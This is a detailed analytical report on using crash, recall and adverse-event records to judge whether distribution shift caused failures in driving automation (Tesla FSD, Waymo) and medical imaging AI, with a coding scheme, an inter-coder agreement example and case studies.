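NTSB reports are far fewer and much more detailed. The one cited above covers two fatal crashes of Ford cars using the hands-free BlueCruise system. It is more than a hundred pages long and draws on recorded speed and braking, camera images, and the drivers' phone records and blood tests.

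### Coding a report

Start by removing duplicates. One crash can produce several reports, so a coder should group those that share NHTSA's incident identifier and keep the latest version of each. Then answer four questions about each incident, noting the passage that supports each answer:

1. What did the sensor record? The object may be clear in the data, faint or missing.
2. Did the system perceive it correctly?
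3. Given what it perceived, did the system decide correctly?
4. What did the human do, and did the system give them a fair chance to act?

"Cannot tell" is a permitted answer to all four. The code depends on where the chain first breaks:

| First break in the chain | Code |
|---|---|
| The sensor failed | Non-shift cause |
| Conditions such as glare or a new scanner altered the signal, and the system misread it | Appearance shift |
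| The signal was good but the object or situation was unusual, and the system misread it | Content shift |
| The signal was good and the object ordinary, but the system misread it | Cannot tell |
| The system perceived the scene correctly and gave the usual response where an exception or a new rule applied | Concept shift |
| The system perceived the scene correctly and followed a bad rule | Non-shift cause |
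| The system worked as designed and a person misused it | Non-shift cause |
| The record leaves out the step that matters | Cannot tell |

The table omits prevalence shift because detecting it requires error rates over many cases, not a single incident. The shift codes are provisional because the coder hasn't seen the training data. "Content shift" here means that the situation looks like one that training data would rarely contain.

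Take an invented report:

> An automated delivery van hit a mattress lying in its lane at 31 mph. The sun was low ahead, and part of the camera image was white. The lidar returned a clear shape. The system classified the object as steam and did not brake. A remote operator was on duty but received no alert.

The lidar recorded the mattress and the camera may have missed it, so the answer to the first question is "clear in one sensor, doubtful in the other". The system perceived the mattress wrongly. Driving on would have been reasonable if the object had been steam, and the operator had no chance to act, so the failure was in perception. A mattress on the road is unusual, and the glare did not affect the lidar, so content shift is the more likely code. But the system may have relied mainly on the camera, in which case the glare mattered. The coder should enter content shift as probable and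 appearance shift as possible.

Small changes to the report would change the code assigned to the incident. If the van had classified the object as debris and kept going under a rule that allows driving over low objects, the cause would be the rule, and adding glare or mattresses to the training data would not fix it. If the maker had withheld the narrative, the coder would know only that the van hit something on a dry road.

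These judgements vary between readers, so two people should code every report independently and publish how often they agreed before discussing their answers. Raw agreement can overstate how well they agree on causes when many reports are uninformative. Suppose two coders agree on 80 of 100 reports, and 52 of those agreements are on "cannot tell". At least one coder names a cause in each of the other 48 reports, and they agree on only 28 of them (58%).

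Cohen's kappa is a standard correction for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if both coders assigned codes at random, each keeping the proportions they actually used. If each used "cannot tell" for 60% of reports, "non-shift cause" for 20%, and appearance and content shift for 10% each, then p_e = 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.42. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.42) / 0.58 ≈ 0.66. The published result should also include the share of reports coded "cannot tell", since a list of causes is weaker if only a tenth of the reports had enough information to code than if most did.

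*Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an attempt to automate the reading of medical device records, in which language-processing tools were not accurate enough for the researchers' needs. A current language model may well do better and could serve as a third coder, provided that someone measures its agreement with the two human coders.

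### How incomplete the road records are

NTSB counted the driver-assistance reports that makers filed under NHTSA's order between July 2021 and December 2025. Tesla filed 2,439, about 85% of the total. The next two makers filed 99 and 60, eight others filed between 10 and 31 each, and nine filed fewer than ten each.

Much of the gap probably comes from how makers learn of crashes. Tesla's cars transmit data to the company, which was the source for 83% of its reports. The share for all other makers combined was about a quarter, calculated from NTSB's percentages. Ford's data link did not transmit whether an airbag had deployed. The company learned of one of the two fatal BlueCruise crashes from an online forum nearly two weeks later, and of the other about a month later, when NTSB investigators called. Driver assistance is also common in other makers' cars. In a study of nine large makers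 that did not include Tesla, 54% of model-year 2023 vehicles had lane centring, which NTSB treats as a sign of Level 2 capability.

The NTSB concluded that the database probably doesn't reflect the full extent of these crashes or the factors that contribute to them. It recommended that NHTSA require new Level 2 cars to automatically notify the manufacturer of a reportable crash.

The counts can't be used to rank makers. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that companies don't have to submit the number of vehicles they have on the road or the distance driven, so nobody can turn the counts into rates. Ranking causes by the number of reports is just as risky, because the ranking would mostly describe Tesla's cars. The automatic reports that make up most of the database can also lack detail. A maker may learn within minutes that an airbag deployed but still not know the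 road conditions or whether anyone was hurt.

#### Redaction

Manufacturers may ask NHTSA to withhold three fields as confidential business information: the version of the automation, whether the vehicle was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. NHTSA hides the text while its lawyers consider the request. The object hit and the road surface remain public, but the withheld fields are the most likely to explain the cause.

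In October 2025, two Teslas stopped in live freeway lanes with driver assistance engaged. Other vehicles ran into them, and both Tesla drivers died. Tesla withheld all three fields in both reports, according to Popa (2026), *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*. A car might stop like this because it detected an obstacle that wasn't there, which would be a perception error and possibly the result of a distribution shift. It might also stop because the driver had stopped responding, which could be the system working as designed, or because the driver braked. Without the narrative, both crashes have to be classified as "cannot tell".

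Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* accepts that some technical details deserve protection but objects to redacting crash descriptions, which researchers need to understand how crashes happen.

Even investigators with full access may find little recorded data. In one BlueCruise crash, the module that records the system's data did not capture the crash. In the other, it kept only the last two seconds, with very low-resolution camera images. Investigators needed Ford's help even to establish whether BlueCruise was on.

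### What MAUDE leaves out

Medical incident records have similar gaps. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) links 943 MAUDE reports from 2010 to 2023 to devices that use machine learning. Of these, 594 (63%) involve just two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose meter that works with a phone app. Neither reads medical images, so the total overstates the amount of evidence about imaging.

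None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event. The date was missing from 32% and the reporter's occupation from 30%, compared with 22% and 13% for medical devices in general. Location matters because a new hospital, with its own scanners and patients, is an obvious place to look for distribution shift.

The FDA's event categories are a poor guide to the cause of a failure. Babic and colleagues found two reports filed as deaths, and both narratives indicated that the device wasn't to blame. In another case, filed as an injury, heart-scan software gave a patient a false negative, but the company's investigation traced the error to a human analyst. A coder would need the narrative to record this as a non-shift cause rather than blame the device, and would have to rely on the company's own account.

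The problem codes do not separate AI errors from other software faults. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists 27 top-level categories of device problem, and a single category covers all software, including AI, so a misread scan and a crashed program can get the same code.

Babic and colleagues point out that MAUDE has no way to report covariate shift or concept drift, because a change in the patients or in the relation between symptoms and disease is not an "adverse event". Each report concerns one incident, while a shift may be visible only across a group. In their example, a device estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, and 30 of them have it. The device is clearly miscalibrated, but none of the 70 healthy patients could prove it from their own result, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may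 still be healthy. Individual reports also hide prevalence shift. In the earlier screening example, most of the classifier's flags would be wrong, but each would look like an ordinary false alarm.

Babic and colleagues note that clinicians may also stop using a tool that performs badly and not report the problem. Even reportable events can be missing from the records. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a study that found an undercount of at least 12,000 adverse events across medical devices generally, after the FDA allowed some companies to send incomplete, inaccurate or late information.

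Recall records are easier to handle because there are fewer of them, but they contain only the problems that led to a correction or withdrawal. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) cites a count in which 43 of 903 devices that use AI were recalled, and notes that such records can't be used to reliably estimate how often AI causes harm.

Given these gaps, the list works best as a set of causes, with the number of reports as secondary information. One well-documented case is enough for an entry. MAUDE holds only two reports on a heart-monitoring platform called WAVE, but both describe emergency alerts that never reached the intended staff, a failure that could be fatal if it recurred.

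### Why an incident cannot show that an augmentation failed

Public records rarely include which augmentations a developer used. Papers and technical reports describe common practice, but a company's training recipe is usually secret and may change with each software release. The comparison is therefore between published practice and reported conditions, and it can't prove that a particular augmentation failed in a particular product.

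Suppose ten crash reports describe low sun, and published training recipes include random changes of brightness. The developer may never have used these changes, may have used them too weakly to matter, or may have used them well enough to prevent ninety other crashes, which would not have produced reports. The ten reports are consistent with all three explanations. Only a test for demonstrated coverage, on real footage of low sun, could show which is correct.

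Better reporting forms would help a little. Babic and colleagues propose that makers of medical devices report every three months whether they have significantly updated the training data or changed the conditions of use. A coder could then check whether an incident followed a move to a new kind of hospital, but the form would still need a specific question about augmentation.

The comparison is more informative when a condition recurs in the incident records and no published transformation can produce it. Even then, the gap is in published augmentation practice and may not exist in the product, because the developer may have collected real examples of the condition.

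## Comparing the lists for automated driving

Among documented driving failures, crashes in glare, fog and dust are closest to the conditions that augmentation imitates. Waymo's 2025 and 2026 recalls are a worse match, because in several the car responded to flood water, a school bus or a police officer and then did the wrong thing. Changing how the training images looked would probably not have helped in those cases. The same four questions, about the sensor, perception, the decision and the human, apply to every case.

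### Tesla crashes in glare, fog and dust

In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation, PE24031, into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust with FSD engaged. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

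In March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, the stage that typically precedes a recall. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage, reports that the count had risen to nine crashes, one of them fatal. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the investigation now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles.

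In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed further crashes in similar surroundings. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The count of nine crashes may be too low, since Tesla said gaps in its data and labelling kept it from identifying such crashes consistently.

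The investigation still appears to be open as of December 2026. Its latest known step is NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a 2 July letter with 24 requests for Tesla to answer by 12 August.

Appearance shift is the most likely code, meaning that glare or fog altered the signal and the system misread the scene. But if the sun had turned the relevant part of the image solid white, the camera would have recorded no information there, and the code would be sensor failure. The published summaries don't distinguish between the two for individual crashes.

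A car in these conditions has to see as much as the image still allows and recognise when that isn't enough. A sensor less affected by the conditions also makes it safer. Augmentation could help much more with some of these needs than with others.

Artificial fog and brightness changes are meant to train a model to recognise objects despite poor visibility. The standard corruption benchmark includes both, but not glare or dust. The fog formula could imitate a thin, even haze of dust if the developer changed the colour of the added light to brown, but it would be a poor model of a dense plume behind a lorry.

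The evidence from real images is mixed even for fog. Filters and generated video each improved a lane detector on real foggy footage, but simulated fog did not help an object detector on real fog. Neither experiment tested glare or dust.

Tesla apparently responded to glare by changing how the system handles the camera's signal. In April 2025 it told investors that "direct photon counting" eliminates the degradation glare causes. When NHTSA upgraded the case, it did not know when Tesla had deployed the change or on which cars, and it has since asked for the test results.

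**Recognising that the view is too poor** is a separate task with its own labels. Artificial fog can supply training examples, because the developer knows the visibility in each picture, but the right label also depends on the car's speed. Suppose a driver needs 3 seconds to take over and start braking, and the car then slows at 7 m/s². At 65 mph (29 m/s), it travels about 87 m before braking and another 60 m while braking, for a total of 147 m. Fog with a visibility of 100 m is too thick for that speed. At 25 mph the total is about 42 m, so the same fog is acceptable. The usual augmentation method keeps the original label and ignores speed, so a model can't learn this distinction from it.

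NHTSA has asked Tesla how many training, validation and test examples of fog, glare and airborne dust went into two versions of its "vision failsafe", and how many missed and false alarms each version produced. But it did not ask for separate counts of real and artificial examples, so even a full answer might not show how much augmentation contributed.

The alert itself may be part of the problem. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. If a driver overlooks a correct but silent warning, the cause is the alert's design rather than any distribution shift.

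Augmentation cannot add another sensor to a car. Tesla began switching from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and it introduced its system for detecting degraded cameras as part of that change. One document Tesla gave NHTSA is titled "Radar Saves Us", and the agency considers it particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. NHTSA has not concluded that radar would have prevented the nine crashes.

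Tesla started work on an update to the detection system on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it.

NHTSA defines reduced visibility as a condition that the car cannot clear. Ordinary rain and darkness can fall outside this definition because wipers and headlights deal with them. Yet rain and night are among the most common weather augmentations. They are also two of the three conditions in which generated video has improved results on real footage. There is much less evidence that augmentation helps with glare and dust, which are central to the investigation.

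### Flood water and school buses

The flooded-road recall covers 3,791 Waymo vehicles. According to NHTSA's recall record, an empty robotaxi came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road on 20 April 2026, detected water that was "potentially untraversable", and drove on at reduced speed. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away and that nobody was hurt.

The car had detected the hazard, so the first clear failure is in the decision, and the case is coded as a non-shift cause. The word "potentially" leaves some doubt. The software may have treated the water as shallow, which would be a perception error and perhaps content shift. Waymo left the recall form's field for the cause blank.

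A generated flood scene would help with the second explanation only if its label included the water's depth. Brown water can look much the same at 10 cm and at a metre, so a developer who asks only for "a flooded street" won't know the depth, which determines whether the car should stop.

Waymo's interim remedy was to keep its cars away from such roads. It changed its maps and added weather-related restrictions on the day of the incident, and was still developing a final remedy when it filed the recall in May. These restrictions limit the conditions the car encounters rather than expanding the range it can handle, as augmentation tries to do.

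The school-bus recall is a clearer case of a bad decision. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, traces the fault to a feature that stops the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. While a car was waiting for a bus with flashing lights or an extended stop arm, the software could calculate that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car would then move off to clear the path.

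The feature had existed for some time without causing this behaviour, which first appeared with a software release of 20 August 2025. The release changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. School buses and the law on passing them had not changed, so the fault came from the release and should be coded as a non-shift cause. It could be called a shift inside the system, since the new predictor gave the rest of the software different inputs, but altering camera images would not reproduce those changes.

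Waymo installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025, but the incidents continued. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the size of that majority is unclear because the total is hidden. Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March.

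In a letter, Austin's school district counted 19 illegal passings by Waymo cars since the start of the school year. Five of them came after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. The rollout lasted until 17 November, so some of those five cars may still have been running the old software. In one of the five cases, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

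The query is meant to establish why incidents continued after the fix. The cars may still have followed the old rule in some situations, or they may have failed to recognise some buses. Until NHTSA reports its findings, the later incidents have to go under "cannot tell".

### Closed lanes and police signals

Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven into closed parts of freeways, and perception seems to be part of the problem. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles, attributes this to the car failing to recognise the closed zone, wrongly giving priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

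The incidents in the filing differ in this respect. In April 2026, six cars in Phoenix did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. This is probably content shift, although the filing doesn't give the number of such signs in the training data. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo gave both causes for these incidents without separating them. If a car sees the cones but drives between them to avoid something else, the problem is its priorities, which more training images of cones would not necessarily fix.

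The remedy addressed both causes. Waymo improved how its software recognizes construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in one. All its driverless vehicles had the new software by 29 June.

It did not stop the incidents. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that recall documents list eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November, none with a collision or injury. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) notes that the last three came just after a 6 November software update meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. California barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. When Rivers wrote at the end of November, that suspension was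 the only remedy.

The new recall, 26E086, covers 4,488 vehicles. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a press report that gave 3,871. That is the figure in the summer filing, so somebody may have confused the two recalls.

The other November recall also covers 4,488 vehicles and is the closest real case to the officer who signals stop under a green light. 界面新闻's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese report on the recall notice, says that a car might not stay stopped after stopping for a police officer's hand signal. The defect affects software that predates an update of 17 September 2026.

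The car stopped at first, so it had presumably recognised the officer's signal. It may then have gone back to following the traffic light, which would be concept shift because the light's usual meaning did not apply. It may instead have lost sight of the officer or misread a later gesture. The report doesn't give a cause, so the code is "cannot tell".

An incident from the week of the California ban fits concept shift better. Rivers reports that police were slowing all traffic on a freeway with a rolling roadblock when a Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to overtake them. Overtaking a slow vehicle is often reasonable, but not when that vehicle is deliberately holding traffic back. As with the green light, a model would not learn this exception from variants of ordinary overtaking scenes.

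None of these cases is a clear example of prevalence shift, which single incidents can't reveal.

### Fail2Drive: one change at a time

Real incidents mix several causes. A simulator can separate them by changing one thing and keeping the road and traffic the same. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) does this in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Its benchmark has 100 pairs of short routes. One route in each pair is an ordinary CARLA scenario, and the other has the same location and traffic conditions but adds something that the standard scenarios lack. These additions make up 17 new types of scenario, and developers may not train on any of them.

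The benchmark uses a driving score (DS), which falls with infractions such as collisions, and the success rate (SR), which is the percentage of routes the model completes successfully. It combines them as a harmonic mean:

HM = 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR)

For example, the model TransFuser++ had a driving score of 75.4 and a success rate of 61.1 on the changed routes, for a combined score of 67.5. That is 16.5% lower than its combined score of 80.8 on the ordinary routes.

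All seven learned models did worse on the changed routes, and their success rates fell by 22.8% on average. The size of the drop depended heavily on what had changed. The table gives averages for the four models that drove reliably on the ordinary routes. The figure in the last row is the mean of the four published results.

| What changed | Examples | Average drop in combined score |
|---|---|---|
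| The look of something the car must slow or stop for | An animal in place of a pedestrian; snow or stickers on a stop sign | 7.2% |
| The shape, position or type of an obstacle the car must steer around | A car parked at an odd angle; roadworks without the warning sign | 33.6% |
| The behaviour required | A completely blocked road; people walking along the lane | 53.6% |
| Something the car should ignore | Roadworks beside the road; a picture of a child on a bus stop | 4.4% |

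The stop signs are the part of the benchmark that most resembles augmentation, and they caused few problems. Three of the four models were unaffected. The fourth, SimLingo, committed stop-sign infractions in 33% of scenarios, up from 6%. It still recognised the signs but stopped too far from the line.

Layout changes hurt performance much more, and the failures resembled Waymo's trouble with construction zones. Removing the main warning sign from a roadworks scene cut TransFuser++'s score from 33 points to zero. Another model, PlanT 2.0, dropped from 100 to zero when the cones were missing but the large sign remained. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that the models associate particular objects with a lane change and do not identify which parts of the road are free.

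PlanT 2.0 does not use a camera, so image augmentation could not have helped it. Even though the simulator gives it the true positions of the objects around it, it had the largest overall drop of the seven models, 25.0%, and lost 69.5% on fully blocked roads.

TransFuser++ uses lidar as well as a camera, but it did not respond to obstacles that were plainly visible in the lidar data. In another test, it correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road but still planned to drive at full speed. An extra sensor is therefore useful only if the software has learned to act on the sensor's data. This also matters for the argument about Tesla's radar.

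The rows are hard to compare directly because their ordinary routes differ. The routes matched to the blocked roads and the people in the lane have no obstacle, so the 53.6% drop reflects the difficulty of the situation as well as its novelty. In the animal case, the animal replaces a pedestrian who was already there. A hand-written driving program with full knowledge of the scene succeeded on 95.3% of the changed routes, so nearly all of them were solvable.

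The models were also trained on a narrow set of simulated scenarios, whereas commercial systems are trained on far more varied driving. Gerstenecker and colleagues don't claim that their results transfer to real roads. Still, the ordering fits the incident records. Among the cases where the car had to act, changes in appearance that didn't affect the required action did the least harm.

### Can staged scenes fill the gap?

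One objection is that this comparison treats augmentation as a set of filters, when developers can now simulate almost any scenario. Fail2Drive includes tools for building new scenarios, and its hand-written driver can record correct responses to them for training. World models can generate realistic camera and lidar data for floods and blocked roads. Developers can train a planner in these scenes and penalise it for driving into the water, so the scenes can train decisions as well as perception.

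The reply is right about what can be produced. School buses are an obvious case to test, and a staged one might even have revealed the fault in the August 2025 release before any real bus was involved, if the simulated traffic had triggered the same mistaken prediction.

The Waymo cases also show that being able to simulate a scene doesn't guarantee a fix. By June 2026 the company knew that its cars drove into closed freeway lanes, and it had a world model that could presumably generate cones in any arrangement. At least eleven more incidents followed its first fix. Waymo wrote in its filing that it released the school-bus update "following successful validation", but those incidents also continued. The public documents don't describe what Waymo simulated, so the cause could be missing scenes, unrealistic scenes, or a planner that learned the wrong behavior from good scenes. To demonstrate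 coverage in either case, Waymo would have to measure an improvement at real lane closures or around real school buses.

Fail2Drive also leaves the question open. It measures how badly models perform in new situations, but because it bars training on its scenarios, it does not measure how much such training would help.

A second reply is that the records omit prevented incidents. Eleven entries into closed lanes would be a failure rate of about 0.1% if Waymo's cars met 10,000 closures in the autumn, but 11% if they met only 100. The recall documents can't be used to tell these cases apart. Waymo's own figure of 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, which Rivers quotes, suggests that its cars handle most situations well, but it doesn't show how much augmentation contributes.

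This is a good reason not to treat the cases as a measure of how well augmentation works overall. It may also explain part of the pattern. Appearance shift is largely missing from the Waymo recalls, which could be due to effective augmentation, a large amount of real footage, the cars' lidar and radar, or restrictions on driving in bad weather. The visibility crashes involve Tesla's cars, which use only cameras. Neither the presence nor the absence of incidents identifies a specific cause, so an absence can't serve as evidence that augmentation covered the condition.

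### The cases side by side

The Tesla investigation is split across three rows because augmentation relates differently to each need. "None shown" means there is no public test on real examples of the condition.

| Case | What failed | Kind of shift | Nominal coverage | Demonstrated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla: seeing in glare, fog and dust | FSD lost track of vehicles ahead or never detected them | Appearance shift, probable | Good for fog; partial for glare and dust | Mixed for fog: better lane detection, no gain in one object-detection study; none shown for glare or dust |
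| Tesla: recognising a poor view | No warning, or one that came too late | Appearance shift, probable; alert design, possible | Possible, if the labels take visibility and speed into account | None shown |
| Tesla: no second sensor | Cameras had no backup when they degraded | Non-shift cause | None | Not applicable |
| Waymo: flooded road | The car detected the water, slowed and drove on | Non-shift cause, probable; content shift, possible | Generated floods, if the label includes depth and the right action | None shown |
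| Waymo: school buses before the fix | The software moved the car to avoid blocking a priority vehicle | Non-shift cause | None from image changes; staged encounters could test the decision | None shown |
| Waymo: school buses after the fix | Under investigation | Cannot tell | Depends on the cause | None shown |
| Waymo: closed freeway lanes | The car did not recognise the closure, or gave other hazards priority | Content shift and non-shift cause, both probable | None from filters; generated layouts for the recognition failures | None shown |
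| Waymo: police hand signals | The car stopped and then moved off | Cannot tell; concept shift, possible | Only if a person supplies the right response | None shown |
| Waymo: rolling roadblock | The car tried to overtake the police | Concept shift, probable | Only if a person supplies the right response | None shown |

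## Comparing the lists for medical imaging

In medical imaging, augmentation has a good record of reducing failures caused by a new scanner or a new way of staining tissue. Random changes of colour and contrast during training have improved results on real images from hospitals that were not in the training data. But most incident reports involve broken machines, and some of the best-studied field failures came from differences between hospitals in how common a disease was, or from a decision threshold that no longer fitted the images.

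### What the incident records contain

Between January 2015 and October 2021, the FDA's MAUDE database received 266 reports on 25 devices that researchers could confirm used machine learning. The researchers classed data input as the main cause in 218 of the reports (82%). In 203 of those 218 cases, the device captured no data, usually because of a mechanical or electrical fault, so these were not cases of distribution shift. In the other 15, the device recorded a faulty image, such as one with artefacts, a missing portion or a known lesion that barely showed.

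One model of mammography machine accounts for 184 of the 266 reports (69%). Its arm moved without a command, parts overheated or came loose, and scans stopped halfway. When a scan is aborted, the software has no image to analyze, so altering the training images would not help. Excluding that machine leaves 82 reports and lowers the share involving data input to roughly 40%.

Another 28 reports (11%) describe problems within the device, and 25 of these involve wrong results, such as an incorrect heart rate or a misplaced surgical screw. These 25 reports and the 15 about faulty images are the most likely to involve a distribution shift. They make up 15% of the total, and most would still go under "cannot tell" because the reports rarely establish why the result was wrong.

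Problems with use account for only 18 reports (7%), but 10 of those describe harm to a patient, compared with 33 of the 248 reports of device problems. Use problems were therefore about four times as likely to involve harm. In five cases, a home heart monitor gave a reading of "normal sinus rhythm" to people having a heart attack, and one of them put off getting help because of it. The monitor detects irregular rhythms and cannot detect a heart attack, so the readings may have been correct. Distribution shift did not cause these problems, and a model trained on more varied heartbeats would have given the same readings.

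Use problems and image-quality problems can also overlap. In one report, a patient died after an ultrasound scan failed to show a leaking heart valve. The operator had replaced the manufacturer's settings. The report counts as a use problem, although the immediate effect was a changed image.

One of the clearer signs of content shift in MAUDE comes from a laboratory test. The microbe-identification system behind many of the reports compares each sample with a library of known profiles. Babic and colleagues found that many of its misidentifications appear to stem from limits in that library. Augmenting the existing profiles with noise would not add a missing species.

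#### Recalls

Recall records describe causes too broadly for this comparison. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 authorised devices to the FDA's recall database and found 182 recall events involving 60 devices. Manufacturers attributed 109 of the events to diagnostic or measurement errors, 44 to delayed or lost function, 14 to physical hazards and 13 to biochemical ones. The largest category covers wrong readings without identifying what caused them.

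*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues) uses the FDA's own cause labels for 162 recalls. Software design accounts for 68 (42%), and another 37 (23%) were still under investigation. None of the labels refers to a change of scanner, patients or hospital, and neither do MAUDE's problem codes.

Many recalls probably have more to do with the hardware than with the model. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* reports that manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of products that combine software with hardware, compared with 2.1% of standalone software products.

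Lee and colleagues also found that devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, after adjusting for company type, year and medical specialty. Untested models failing in new settings would produce this pattern, but so would careless engineering in general.

### A chest X-ray model that recognised the hospital

Field studies are more useful for medical imaging because researchers can compare hospitals, machines and dates directly. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

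They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A model trained on Mount Sinai and NIH images scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those two systems combined, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. (Indiana had just 39 pneumonia cases, so the true figure there could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885.)

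The 0.931 was misleading. On Mount Sinai patients alone the same model scored 0.805, and on NIH patients alone 0.733. Much of the combined score came from telling the two hospitals apart, since Mount Sinai patients were far more likely to have pneumonia. A rule that ignored the X-ray and ranked patients by hospital would have scored 0.861. A network trained to identify the hospital from an X-ray was right more than 99.9% of the time for both Mount Sinai and NIH.

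To test this explanation, the team built training sets that differed only in where the pneumonia cases came from. Every set contained 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals, and 5% of all patients had pneumonia. When the disease was much more common at one hospital than at the other, the model did better on new patients from the same mixture, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. When both hospitals had a 5% rate, performance in Indiana was consistent with performance on new patients from the two training hospitals.

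When a disease is more common at some hospitals than others, a model can learn to predict it by recognising the hospital. This combines prevalence shift with a shortcut, a clue that predicts the label in the training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. Random changes of brightness and contrast might hide some signs of the hospital but would leave others, such as the letters on an X-ray that mark the patient's left or right side. If the training data is sampled so that the disease is equally common at each hospital, recognising the hospital no longer helps the model predict the label, whatever clue it uses.

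Models for detecting COVID-19 had the same weakness. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports that models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospital systems. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays*, researchers tried to remove the clues by hand. They cropped the images to the lungs and avoided large age differences between the groups, but the models still learned to recognise the source of the data. One possible clue is posture, because very ill patients are more often X-rayed lying down. Posture is partly a consequence of the illness, so a developer can't treat it as noise and randomise it with a filter.

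### Eye photographs in Thai clinics

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand. Google's system for detecting diabetic eye disease had a different problem there, because it required better images than the clinics could often provide. Nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease.

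The poor light is an appearance shift, but unlike the Teslas in glare, the system detected that the image was poor and rejected it. This protected patients from some wrong diagnoses but meant they had to make an extra trip. Brightness, noise and blur augmentation might let a model read more of the dim images, and Google's team considered adjusting the model to handle imperfect ones. If the photograph has lost the small blood vessels that show the disease, rejecting it is the right decision, and a better lamp would help more than augmentation.

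Augmentation would not have fixed the delays caused by the internet connection either. The system sent images away for processing, and one nurse described screening only ten patients in two hours because of the delays.

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a prospective study of 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme, found that the system was 94.7% accurate at detecting disease that threatens sight. But poor images were still common, and Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* gives rejection rates of 8% to 39% in Thailand. Accuracy can therefore be high even when many patients leave without a result.

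### Mammography software and the moving threshold

The clearest case of a change in equipment making a model perform badly comes from breast screening. A Scottish screening service tested a commercial AI system called Mia on 55,916 past screenings. Mia gives each woman a score between 0 and 1 and recommends recalling her for more tests if the score is above a threshold. With the supplier's original threshold, it would have recalled 47.7% of the women, while the service had recalled 5.0%. Mia's training data included images from the manufacturer of the service's machines, but nobody had evaluated it on that model of machine.

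Mia's recall rate also jumped partway through the period, at a different date on each of four machines, and the dates matched an upgrade of the machines' software. Before the upgrade, with a first adjusted threshold, Mia's monthly recall rate was between 8% and 13%. Afterwards it was between 24% and 39%. The human reader's rate hardly changed. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) describes what is probably the same incident, though it reports a fourfold rise. The upgrade changed the sharpness of the images in a way that was hardly visible.

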